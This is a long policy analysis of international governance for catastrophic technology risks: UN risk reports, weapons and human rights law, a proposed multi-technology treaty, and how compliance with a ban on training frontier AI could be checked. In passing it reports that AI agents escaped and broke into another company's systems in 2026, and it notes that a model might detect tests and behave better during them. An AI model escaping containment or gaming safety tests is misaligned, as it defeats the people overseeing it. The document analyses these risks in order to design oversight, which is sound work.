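The United Nations (2024) planned to publish the promised risk report before the summit, with help from a research institute at the National University of Singapore. It eventually appeared in July 2025 as the United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025). Staff found over 100 risks in more than 40 existing reports and cut the list to 28 after consulting outside institutions and running exercises in which people challenged the draft. They then surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups in 136 countries.

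The respondents judged which risks were most important and which ones international institutions were least prepared for. The 11 risks that combined high importance with low preparedness became "global vulnerabilities". They include the negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies, according to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. Misinformation stood out as extremely important and poorly prepared for, according to the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* website.

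The survey measures opinion, which the United Nations acknowledges is different from technical assessment. The UN argues that perceptions matter because they determine which policies people will support. That is true, and the finding that people in so many countries feel unprepared for AI is useful. But a survey can't reveal a danger that respondents have never heard of. Putting AI and frontier technologies in one item makes this worse, because a respondent worried about chatbots replacing office workers would give the same answer as one worried about molecular weapons.

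The table compares the schemes by what happens to information about a threat.

| Scheme | What goes in | Who judges it | What comes out | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Act | Published research and expert advice | Homeland Security and FEMA, with outside researchers | A report every ten years | Congress receives it, but nobody has to prevent anything |
| UN Office on Strategic Threats (proposed) | Studies from around the world | Not decided | Assessments and coordinated research | Nobody |
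| Emergency Platform (proposed) | News of a disaster that has begun | The Secretary-General | A meeting of those who can help | Those invited, if they agree |
| Pact for the Future, Action 54(a) | Ideas from UN staff and governments | The Secretary-General's office, in consultation with governments | Options for a better response | Nobody so far |
| UN Global Risk Report | Survey answers | The people surveyed | A comparison of 28 risks | Nobody |

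None of the UN schemes makes anyone responsible for reviewing the technical evidence on all the threats each year and telling governments when something has changed. The UN has been more willing to fund such work on one threat at a time. Besides the panel on AI, it created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Guterres appointed that panel's members in July 2025, according to the United Nations.

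### Whether it would only add another report

Many risk reports already exist. The World Academy of Art and Science has compiled a chart of them, with an appendix of 22 organisations that publish such reports and books, most of which appear every year. An office that could only assess and advise might produce one more report, which busy ministers would have little reason to read. The record of other scientific bodies that have worked without authority for decades gives this objection some support.

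The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the most discouraging example. Since 1990 its scientists have assessed the evidence about every five to seven years, and governments have negotiated three climate treaties. Yet the estimates Rhodes and Kemp collected in 2019 still put warming at about 3°C by 2100. The panel gave governments a common account of the facts, without which a treaty might have been impossible, but it could not make emissions cuts cheap or make any country cut first.

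Scientific advice on the ozone layer has been far more effective. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review their controls against the latest science at least every four years. The original treaty cut the main chemicals by only half, and governments tightened it several times as evidence of damage grew. The scientists had no more authority than climate scientists do, but governments had to discuss their findings on a fixed date, and industry could afford what they recommended.

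Asteroid specialists coordinate their warnings without a treaty that obliges them to act. Their network links observatories around the world and has agreed in advance to notify the UN if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in 2032 passed that threshold. The network issued its notice without having to debate whether the risk was high enough or whom to tell, and space agencies began to discuss their options. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent in February before new observations all but ruled out an impact.

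Governments can cooperate on asteroids more easily because none of them wants an impact or gains from hiding one. An office that reported on AI or molecular weapons would study work that companies and armies want to keep secret. It would depend on published papers and on what governments chose to share, as the UN's AI panel does. It would also have to tell powerful members that their laboratories were creating a global danger. Climate scientists' experience is probably a better guide than asteroid monitoring to how those members would react.

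The objection is therefore right about the office as The Millennium Project described it, but a small addition would partly address it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The General Assembly could ask governments and UN agencies to respond to an office's warnings in the same way. It couldn't force governments to reply, but publishing a list of unanswered warnings would at least embarrass those that didn't. An expert body attached to a treaty, like the one Wilson proposes, would have a stronger claim to a reply.

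Another report is also less valuable when many already exist. An office could add little to the science on AI, because the UN's panel, the national testing institutes and many researchers already do that work. It could help governments decide which risks to spend money on, for example by asking whether the next $10 million would do more good in testing AI models or in detecting new pathogens. But its answers would be rough, because it would face the same uncertainty that kept RAND from giving a useful total.

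No official body reports on the threat from molecular manufacturing. An office that assessed all the threats together could give governments a yearly review of published experiments, which they now lack. Its work on neglected threats like this one would justify creating it, even if nobody paid much attention to what it wrote about climate change.

An office with 30 staff and ten threats to cover would have three people for each. Rhodes and Kemp found the same number of staff at the biological weapons treaty and thought its capacity to review new science was extremely limited. The office would do better to rely on existing panels for AI, climate and nuclear war, and to assign most of its staff to threats that have no panel. It would also need to be free to drop a threat that turned out to be imaginary, because listing solar gamma-ray bursts beside nuclear war will make ministers doubt the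 rest of the list.

Such an office could publish its alert thresholds in advance, as the asteroid network does. For molecular manufacturing, it might promise to alert the Security Council when a machine first makes all its own working parts, or when the speed of atom-by-atom construction rises a thousandfold. Specialists would argue about the right thresholds, but they could do so before any government had a weapon to protect.

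## What existing law covers and how one treaty for several technologies would work

An office could warn governments about a new danger, but only law could oblige them to act. Two existing treaties ban kinds of weapons that nanotechnology could help make, and human rights law requires states to protect life. Wilson thought existing law was far from adequate and in 2013 proposed one binding treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI.

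### How far the weapons treaties reach

In 2004 Robert Pinson asked in the *Berkeley Journal of International Law* whether the biological and chemical weapons conventions already prohibit nanotechnology. Wilson cites the article for its warning that nanotechnology weapons could be more powerful than nuclear ones and very difficult to detect. Whether the two conventions apply to a weapon depends on how it harms people, not on how powerful it is.

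The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Wilson describes a possible weapon in which a nanoparticle carries a lethal engineered organism and releases it only after detecting certain genes in the victim. The convention would cover the organism, but probably not a purely mechanical device, which is neither alive nor a toxin. It also permits peaceful research, even where an accident could be catastrophic.

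The Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that kill or injure through their chemical action on the body. Wallach (2009), in *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications*, tests the treaty's limits with a scenario that a US Army institute published in 2005. In the scenario, attackers throw canisters at soldiers in protective clothing. The soldiers' chemical detectors do not go off, their antidotes fail, and the soldiers die with the symptoms of nerve gas poisoning.

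Wallach, a judge on the US Court of International Trade, finds most of the law clear. An army cannot escape the convention by grinding a banned agent into nanoparticles, or by loading it into tiny carriers like those that deliver cancer drugs. The law is less clear about what he calls a nanomimic, a device that has the same effect as a banned poison without a direct chemical reaction. He thinks the convention probably bans that too, because it incorporates a 1925 protocol against poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and that denying this would come close to bad faith. But the argument depends on what diplomats meant by "devices" in the 1920s, and the records are incomplete and contradictory, so he suggests amending the convention to cover nanomachines clearly.

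An amendment would be difficult to pass, since a single member can block it by voting against it. A joint statement by the members on how they interpret the existing text would be easier to get.

A post on a Foresight Institute website, *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?*, went further and suggested classifying nanotechnology weapons in general as large chemicals, because the chemical convention already has inspectors. This might work for nanomimics, but a missile from a molecular factory would kill the same way as any other missile. Neither convention covers the weapons Gubrud feared, such as drones and nuclear warheads in enormous numbers, or the factory that would make them. Using grey goo against people might count as chemical warfare, because its machines would take living tissue apart chemically, but an accidental release would not.

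Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to check, before they adopt any new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. The rule already applies to every kind of weapon, including those that use AI. Article 36 (2017), a disarmament group named after the rule, asks governments to include nanomaterials in these reviews. But each state reviews its own weapons and checks only whether their use would be lawful, so a state could find each drone lawful and still build enough of them to start an arms race.

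### Whether human rights law already requires states to act on AI

No weapons treaty covers a company that loses control of an AI model. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue from four premises that states have a duty to regulate this danger anyway.

1. AI might cause human extinction, though experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. The precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm, is a general principle of international law and is not limited to the environment.
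3. The principle obliges states to act, and does more than permit them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including those that private companies create.

The last premise has good support where the danger is well understood. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, but courts have long held that a state must protect people from dangerous private activities. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad caused by activities on its territory. If an American company's AI agent shut down a bank in Barbados, that reasoning would point to a duty on the United States.

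The second and third premises are the weakest part of the argument. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", but that case was about mining the ocean floor. Druzin and colleagues cite the contrary authorities in their footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limits the precautionary principle in general international law to the environment. Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, endorsed precaution in 2019, but in a passage about climate change and environmental damage.

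One of their main examples, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, also supports their argument less than it seems to. The committee considered a threat to life from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders who complained, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect or move them. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from superintelligence.

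Since the events of 2026, the argument may no longer need the precautionary principle. The committee ordinarily applies the test of whether a threat to life is reasonably foreseeable. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a government could hardly call further escapes unforeseeable. An escape into a hospital's network could kill people, but extinction is still an extrapolation. The law therefore gives good support to a duty to assess, license and supervise frontier laboratories, and much less to a duty to stop them. By the same reasoning, states should at least monitor molecular manufacturing.

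Enforcement is a bigger obstacle. Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals that can hear complaints. But neither the United States nor China allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has never ratified the treaty the committee monitors. The right to life also binds all states, including China, as customary law, but it is hard to see which court could rule on China's compliance. A case against a European government is more realistic.

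The precautionary principle is more useful in the short term if it is read only as permitting governments to act. In a dispute over asbestos, WTO judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from respected sources. A government might need that defence if it adopted President Macron's proposal to make companies accept the Paris principles before selling their models and another country complained. But precaution alone would not be enough. The European Union lost the 1998 case over hormones in beef because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment.

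### What Wilson's treaty would set up

Wilson looked for existing treaties to build on and found none that were adequate. Even bioengineering, which has the most law, is poorly covered. The Cartagena Protocol on living modified organisms deals mainly with trade. If an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory, the protocol requires the government to notify other countries it might reach, but this notification comes too late to prevent the escape. The United States, which has some of the most advanced laboratories, has not joined the protocol.

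His treaty would therefore create a new body of experts with powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could set technical limits on products, require permits, make companies report on their research, or ban a technology completely. Scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society would sit on it, and its rules would apply in every member state.

Members could overrule the experts only by a majority or a two-thirds vote. In a treaty with 190 members, that would take 96 or 127 votes, so the United States and China could not overrule them even if they voted together. A similar vote could bring a new technology under the treaty and bind the states that had voted against it.

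Wilson takes the idea from the Montreal Protocol, whose members can, by a two-thirds vote, tighten limits on chemicals it already controls. But when they added a new family of refrigerants in 2016, they used an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Since governments kept the right to decide whether the new refrigerant controls would bind them, they are unlikely to give up that right for AI.

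Wilson proposes having disputes reviewed by either national "science courts" or an international court that citizens could approach directly. American federal courts usually ask whether expert evidence is testable and generally accepted by scientists, and a warning of extinction is likely to fail both tests. The national science courts, at least, would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones.

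Wilson's own case study, the Large Hadron Collider, shows the risk of requiring judges to give weight to untestable fears. Opponents went to court to stop the collider, and Wilson objects that the scientists who ran it had also judged its safety. An independent assessment would have been better, but judges bound by such a requirement might have stopped a machine that has since run for years without a catastrophe.

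The public would help decide how much risk is acceptable. The experts would have to hold a comment period before major non-urgent decisions, and a separate office would organise public meetings and publish yearly safety reports. Campaign groups could attend as observers unless a third of the members objected, a rule also used in the convention on trade in endangered species. These provisions suit slow decisions, such as whether to allow heritable changes to human genes. They would be less useful for AI, where many decisions would probably be urgent.

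Wilson would also regulate scientists much as bar associations regulate lawyers. Scientists would have to train in the risks of their field, follow a code of conduct, and report colleagues or superiors who broke it. The same rules would cover private and public laboratories. Covering private laboratories matters for AI because private companies do most of the frontier work. A legal duty to report would also protect an employee who revealed an incident the company wanted to hide.

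Dangerous laboratories would have to register, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to international inspectors. They would also need physical security and strong firewalls. Machines that make DNA would carry electronic locators and refuse to produce dangerous sequences. Governments that failed to enforce the rules would pay for significant damage. Every government would have to keep the number of dangerous laboratories low enough to supervise.

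Finally, a committee would review sensitive research before publication and could require scientists to remove details. Wilson had in mind a 2011 experiment that made bird flu spread easily between ferrets, where the danger of publishing lay in a few technical passages. The method would not work as well for an AI model, because the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, contain no separate passage to remove, and a company that releases them cannot recall the copies.

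### Three forms of precaution

Treaties apply the precautionary principle in very different ways. Wilson compares three forms, and the table shows how each would apply to a government that doubts a new AI model is dangerous.

| Form | Wilson's example | Effect on the doubtful government |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The UN climate convention, under which uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone action | It loses an excuse but does not have to do anything in particular |
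| Exception | The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets members restrict trade when evidence is insufficient | It can leave its market open while others close theirs |
| Affirmative | The endangered species convention, whose members must favour conservation when they are uncertain | It has to take precautions |

Wilson wants a binding rule in the affirmative form. An exception would let each country choose its own level of safety, which makes sense for food but not for a virus or a machine that could spread worldwide from the country with the weakest safeguards.

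His example of a binding rule is softer than he suggests, because the wording comes from a resolution that members of the endangered species convention passed, not from the convention itself. The distinction between negative and affirmative forms of the precautionary principle also shows a gap in Druzin and colleagues' argument. A duty to regulate AI needs the affirmative form, but the best-known statement of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is negative.

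### The trigger at work

Wilson accepts that governments will not impose broad rules based on pure speculation, so he proposes a trigger. The experts would first decide whether the available evidence gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeds the acceptable level. If it does, every member state would have to impose the measures the experts choose. The developer could then try to rebut the concern and have the measures lifted.

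He illustrates this with swarms of nanorobots that search for oil underground, which researchers were already working on in a simple form. If a company wanted to release a swarm, the experts would ask whether the robots could copy themselves, what would power them, and whether they could reach the surface. If the company could not answer, the experts might ban releases in every member state but allow tests in sealed tanks.

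The company would have a fair chance of rebutting the concern by showing that the robots cannot copy themselves, or that they need a fuel that does not exist in nature, as the Foresight guidelines recommended. Outside engineers could check either claim by examining the design. The trigger works well here because the danger depends on a few physical features that a designer can leave out.

A frontier AI model is a much harder case. Suppose a company plans to train a successor to the agents that escaped in 2026. The earlier escape would surely give reasonable grounds for concern. The experts might order every member state to forbid such training unless the company isolated the model from the internet and let outsiders test it. The order would have to come before training began, because the 2026 agents escaped while OpenAI was still training and testing them.

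The company would then have to show that its model was safe, and nobody can do this by inspecting the design. It could run the model many times and count the escapes. If the true chance of an escape in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)^n

The company would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in 10,000. That is feasible, but if the company then ran the model a million times a year, it could still have up to 100 escapes a year on average. To show that p is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean runs. Even these would be weak evidence if the model could detect a test and behave better during it.

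The trigger would become a permanent ban if the experts demanded proof that the model would never misbehave, and a formality if they accepted a few weeks of good behaviour. A better rule would let the company rebut the concern by showing that its containment holds even when skilled attackers try to break it with the model's help. This evidence is closer to the nanorobot's missing fuel, because engineers can examine the barriers directly. The rebuttal would apply only while the model stayed contained, so wider release would need a second, more difficult decision.

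International law does not yet put the burden of proving safety on developers in general. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof, but a treaty can. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste had to report studies showing that dumping would be harmless. Such a rule makes sense because the developer usually holds most of the information.

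### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would paralyse governments, because it would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. Slowing AI might prevent a loss of control but delay a vaccine against an engineered pathogen. A moratorium on self-copying machines might prevent grey goo but leave the countries that obeyed without defences against one that cheated. If uncertainty about a catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, it rules out both imposing these restrictions and not imposing them.

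Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Under his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", governments should act against a potentially catastrophic risk even if nobody can put a probability on it, and should choose the cheapest effective means. This is a fair answer to critics who cite him against all regulation of AI, but it does not fully meet his objection, because both restricting AI and leaving it unrestricted could lead to catastrophe. A government following the principle would have to guard against superintelligence and also against a pandemic that superintelligence might have stopped.

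Wilson's fallback rule works better because it takes cost into account. Where research can't establish the probability of a catastrophe, experts would choose precautions against the worst case, and states would have to adopt them if the cost was modest and didn't divert money from other crucial purposes. His example is a fail-safe on any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Adding a shutdown mechanism or isolating a model during training sacrifices little, so there is little risk that the precaution itself would lead to a catastrophe.

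Sunstein's objection still has force against long bans. A government considering one has to compare the danger of the technology with the danger of banning it, however rough the estimates, and precaution is no substitute for that comparison. Unlike an extinction, a ban can be reversed, which favours temporary measures that lapse unless the experts renew them. Wilson's treaty would be better if the experts also had to state, each time they adopted or renewed a measure, what new risks it might create.

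### Two other routes

Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, emphasizes enforcement. In *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks*, which he wrote for The Regulatory Review during the COVID-19 pandemic, he proposes an agreement under which a panel would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority. A risk is urgent if it is about to become unmanageable or if the cost of reducing it is rising fast. Each member would have to counter such risks on its own territory and ask for help if it could not. The other members could use all lawful means to compel a member that refused.

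Kohler expects this to be hard to agree on, so he also proposes an "existential risk sanction clause" that could start sooner. States would add it to any treaty they amended, on trade or any other subject. The clause would let them suspend their obligations to a partner that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. One large power could start spreading the clause on its own. If some members of an important treaty refused the clause, the rest would cancel the treaty and sign a new one without them.

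Even a powerful state would notice losing access to a large market, which gives the clause an advantage over Wilson's treaty, whose fines and courts such a state could ignore. But until Kohler's panel existed, each government would decide for itself whether its partner had failed. The United States and China could each suspend a trade deal because of the other's AI laboratories. Cancelling treaties to insert the clause would be worse, since it might destroy agreements on health or arms that prevent other catastrophes. The clause would be much safer if it applied only to trade, and only after an independent body had found a failure.

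The ETC Group wants governments to examine technologies much earlier, and its campaign on nanotechnology led it to propose an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. The group was better known for demanding a moratorium, but Semiconductor Digest reported that the convention was its highest priority and that its director, Pat Mooney, thought it achievable "down the road". ETC Group's *Nanotech* (2004) called for a new body to track and evaluate technologies, then accept or reject them. ETC Group (2005) insisted that the convention be legally binding and dismissed a code of conduct for nanotechnology as inevitably voluntary.

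Catastrophe is only a small part of what this convention would cover. It would also cover who gains and who loses. For example, the group warned that poor countries were negotiating over trade in raw materials that nanotechnology might soon make irrelevant. It wanted fair representation for developing countries and Indigenous peoples, and a role for the UN bodies that manage existing treaties.

Looking this broadly might catch a danger before anyone had grounds to call it catastrophic, but it would also overload the body, because almost every new product has social effects. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology objected in 2003 that the group was generalising from one technology to others that needed separate treatment. Some governments might accept an international veto over a machine that could kill everyone, but few would let an international body reject a profitable product because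 of its effect on jobs.

ETC Group has also made a more modest request, for an international mechanism to evaluate technologies and share information, which would help poorer governments reach their own decisions. It was still pressing the UN for one in 2019 (ETC Group, 2019). In 2022 the group told a UN science forum that companies were pushing untested technologies onto the market with the support of states afraid of falling behind (Wakeford, 2022, *Inclusive and deliberative forms of TA as a counterweight to corporate dominance*). This describes the AI race well. By then, nearly twenty years of campaigning had not produced the convention.

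### What has changed since 2013

Wilson treated bioengineering as the only immediate danger and put nanotechnology and AI in the future. That is still right for nanotechnology but has held up poorly for AI. He thought AI was nowhere near able to threaten the world and that superhuman AI seemed "a long way off". His examples of progress were a robot that told jokes, a self-driving car and a computer that won a television quiz. He also reported Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. In late 2026, that forecast looks much better than Wilson's own caution.

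The mistake affected the treaty's design. Because bioengineering seemed most urgent, Wilson examined existing law only for that field and wrote his most detailed safeguards for laboratories that handle viruses. His fail-safe for AI would apply only to superintelligent systems that control weapons, so it would not have covered the agents that escaped in 2026. The power to add technologies by vote has held up better because it does not depend on anyone's forecast.

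Wilson also doubted that scientists would keep following non-binding advice to withhold dangerous results. When he wrote, the bird flu researchers were still withholding their data at the request of a US advisory board. The board soon changed its mind, and journals published both main studies in 2012. Because the researchers followed the advice until it changed, the episode does little to support Wilson's case for a committee with legal powers, though other scientists may be less patient.

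Wilson and Baum warned that governments were tired of treaties, that some poor countries could not afford to administer more of them, and that some rich ones disliked international law. They thought it might take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe to overcome this reluctance. They suggested starting with a new international body that would study emerging technologies and only later draft a treaty.

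Wilson and Baum noted that the World Health Organization had produced only one treaty, on tobacco. In December 2021, WHO members agreed to negotiate a second, on pandemics, which they adopted in May 2025. This took almost three and a half years, even though COVID-19 had just killed millions of people and no government wanted to keep it as a weapon.

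## Whether compliance could be checked

A government that gives up a technology its army might want needs to know that its rivals have given it up too. Inspectors can confirm this only if a violation leaves something they can see, count or measure. Training a frontier AI model would be easier to detect than work on molecular manufacturing, because it takes buildings full of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, while molecular manufacturing at its present stage takes only a microscope and a few chemists.

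### An agreement built on counting chips

One of the most detailed plans for checking an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to include every country. These two countries would form its Executive Council, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections.

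The draft limits training but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training instead. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and further training of more than 10^23 operations on a model that existed before the treaty. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission.

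The draft would also require anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to keep them in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to do 10^24. Breaking the ban with a group of chips small enough to avoid monitoring would therefore take a long time.

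These limits are far below current practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the ban begins. Scher's group set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Inspectors would have to watch the biggest sites constantly. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If all its chips worked on one job at the same efficiency as before, it could do 10^24 operations in about eleven minutes. Monthly visits would be too infrequent, so the draft calls for continuous checks, with methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun work the operator had declared and compare the results.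 Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so limiting a site to slow cables would let it serve customers while preventing most large training. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Nuclear inspectors already do much of the work that checking compliance with an AI agreement would require. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. For AI, inspectors still lack chips that reliably report their own use even if the owner is a government trying to deceive them. Scher and colleagues think these chips would take two to five years to develop, and until then people would have to be on site.

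### What inspectors could miss

Small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few household ovens, so inspectors would have to depend on sales records, interviews and informants.

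New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The MIRI group estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the true number is a million and a search finds 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would remain. Together in one building, those chips could do 10^24 operations in a little more than a day. That building would be about the smallest that intelligence agencies could probably find, so the plan might still work, but with almost no margin for error.

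The draft's voting rules are a fixable weakness. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, but the council could make that request only by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, but no member country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, which would do less to reassure countries that don't have good ones.

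Research would be harder to check than chips. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because such work would make a limit on computation ineffective. Inspectors might interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Checking research may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

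According to the draft, a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret programme but might miss a small one. The history of biological weapons suggests this is too optimistic. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on such weapons after joining the treaty that banned them, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is better evidence for offering asylum to defectors than for relying on satellites.

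### How a fixed limit wears away

Better methods and data steadily reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If the amount falls by a factor of f each year, a limit that starts at L must fall after t years to:

L / f^t

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three per year, so after two years the limit would have to drop to a ninth of its original level, or about 1.1 × 10^23 operations, to keep out the same models.

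Newer estimates are higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho gave a best guess of a factor of ten a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between two and fifty. At a factor of ten, the limit must drop to a hundredth in two years, reaching 10^22 operations, the level below which the draft requires no permission.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate, because a small group of chips could soon do what once took a large one.

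| Yearly fall in computation needed | Training limit after two years | Time until the 16-chip limit shrinks to one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 1.2 years |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^20 | 8.5 months |

After that, inspectors would need to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. The MIRI group doubts that anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

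The draft lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. Either the United States or China could therefore block a lasting reduction.

A cap might itself slow improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. In experiments that Epoch AI's Ho describes, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, methods seemed to improve quickly partly because companies kept training larger models, and a cap would remove much of the gain.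 Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the results imply that efficiency improved by a factor of only 2.23 a year.

That figure is a weak basis for a treaty, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations. Ho also attributes much of the progress to better training data, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. MIRI itself published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a month after the draft treaty. Negotiators should therefore plan for a factor of about ten and not count on a lower one. At that rate the plan depends on the ban on research, which is the part inspectors can check least well.

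Another option is to limit a property of the finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Companies would promise not to build models with perplexity below a set level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better training methods would not erode this limit in the same way, because they would lower the measured perplexity.

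But perplexity covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but points out that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, reports that among models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as the ability of the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

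The right perplexity level would also be hard to choose. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's results on a closely related measure have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. And an inspector would need access to the model itself, which a company may guard more closely than its buildings. Measuring perplexity looks useful as a second check on companies that already accept inspectors, but it cannot replace counting chips.

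### When a dangerous model already exists

Limits on training are much less useful once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest publicly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete a model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

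Barnett classifies the ways governments could lose control according to how easily they could recover. Governments can still recover if states refuse inspections or somebody tampers with the monitoring equipment, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, and so are advances in training methods. This is a good argument for starting to track chips before governments have agreed on any limits. A chip register would cost relatively little, and without one governments might later be unable to check compliance with a limit they all wanted.

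The draft treaty lets people run existing models, based on a judgement in August 2025 that those models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. That judgement looks much less safe a year later, after an AI system proved a long-open conjecture within three days. A treaty signed now would probably need checks on what large sites use their models for, as well as on what they train. The draft says it is unclear how hard it would be to check use.

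### What older inspections teach

Inspectors face very different problems with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The table compares these weapons with AI and with a hypothetical molecular factory.

| What inspectors look for | Visibility | Number of sites | Civilian use | Time from breach to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | High, because it gives off radiation and leaves traces | More than 700 declared | Electricity, medicine, research | About a week to a year, depending on the material |
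| Chemical plants | Moderate, because weapons can use ordinary equipment | Several thousand declared | Very wide | Days to weeks |
| Biological laboratories | Low, because a small room may be enough | Many thousands, with no complete list | Medicine, farming, research | Days to weeks |
| AI data centres | High for large sites, low for small ones | A few very large, many small | Very wide | Minutes to days to pass the training limit |
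| Molecular factories | Low until production is large | None | Potentially most of manufacturing | Perhaps days |

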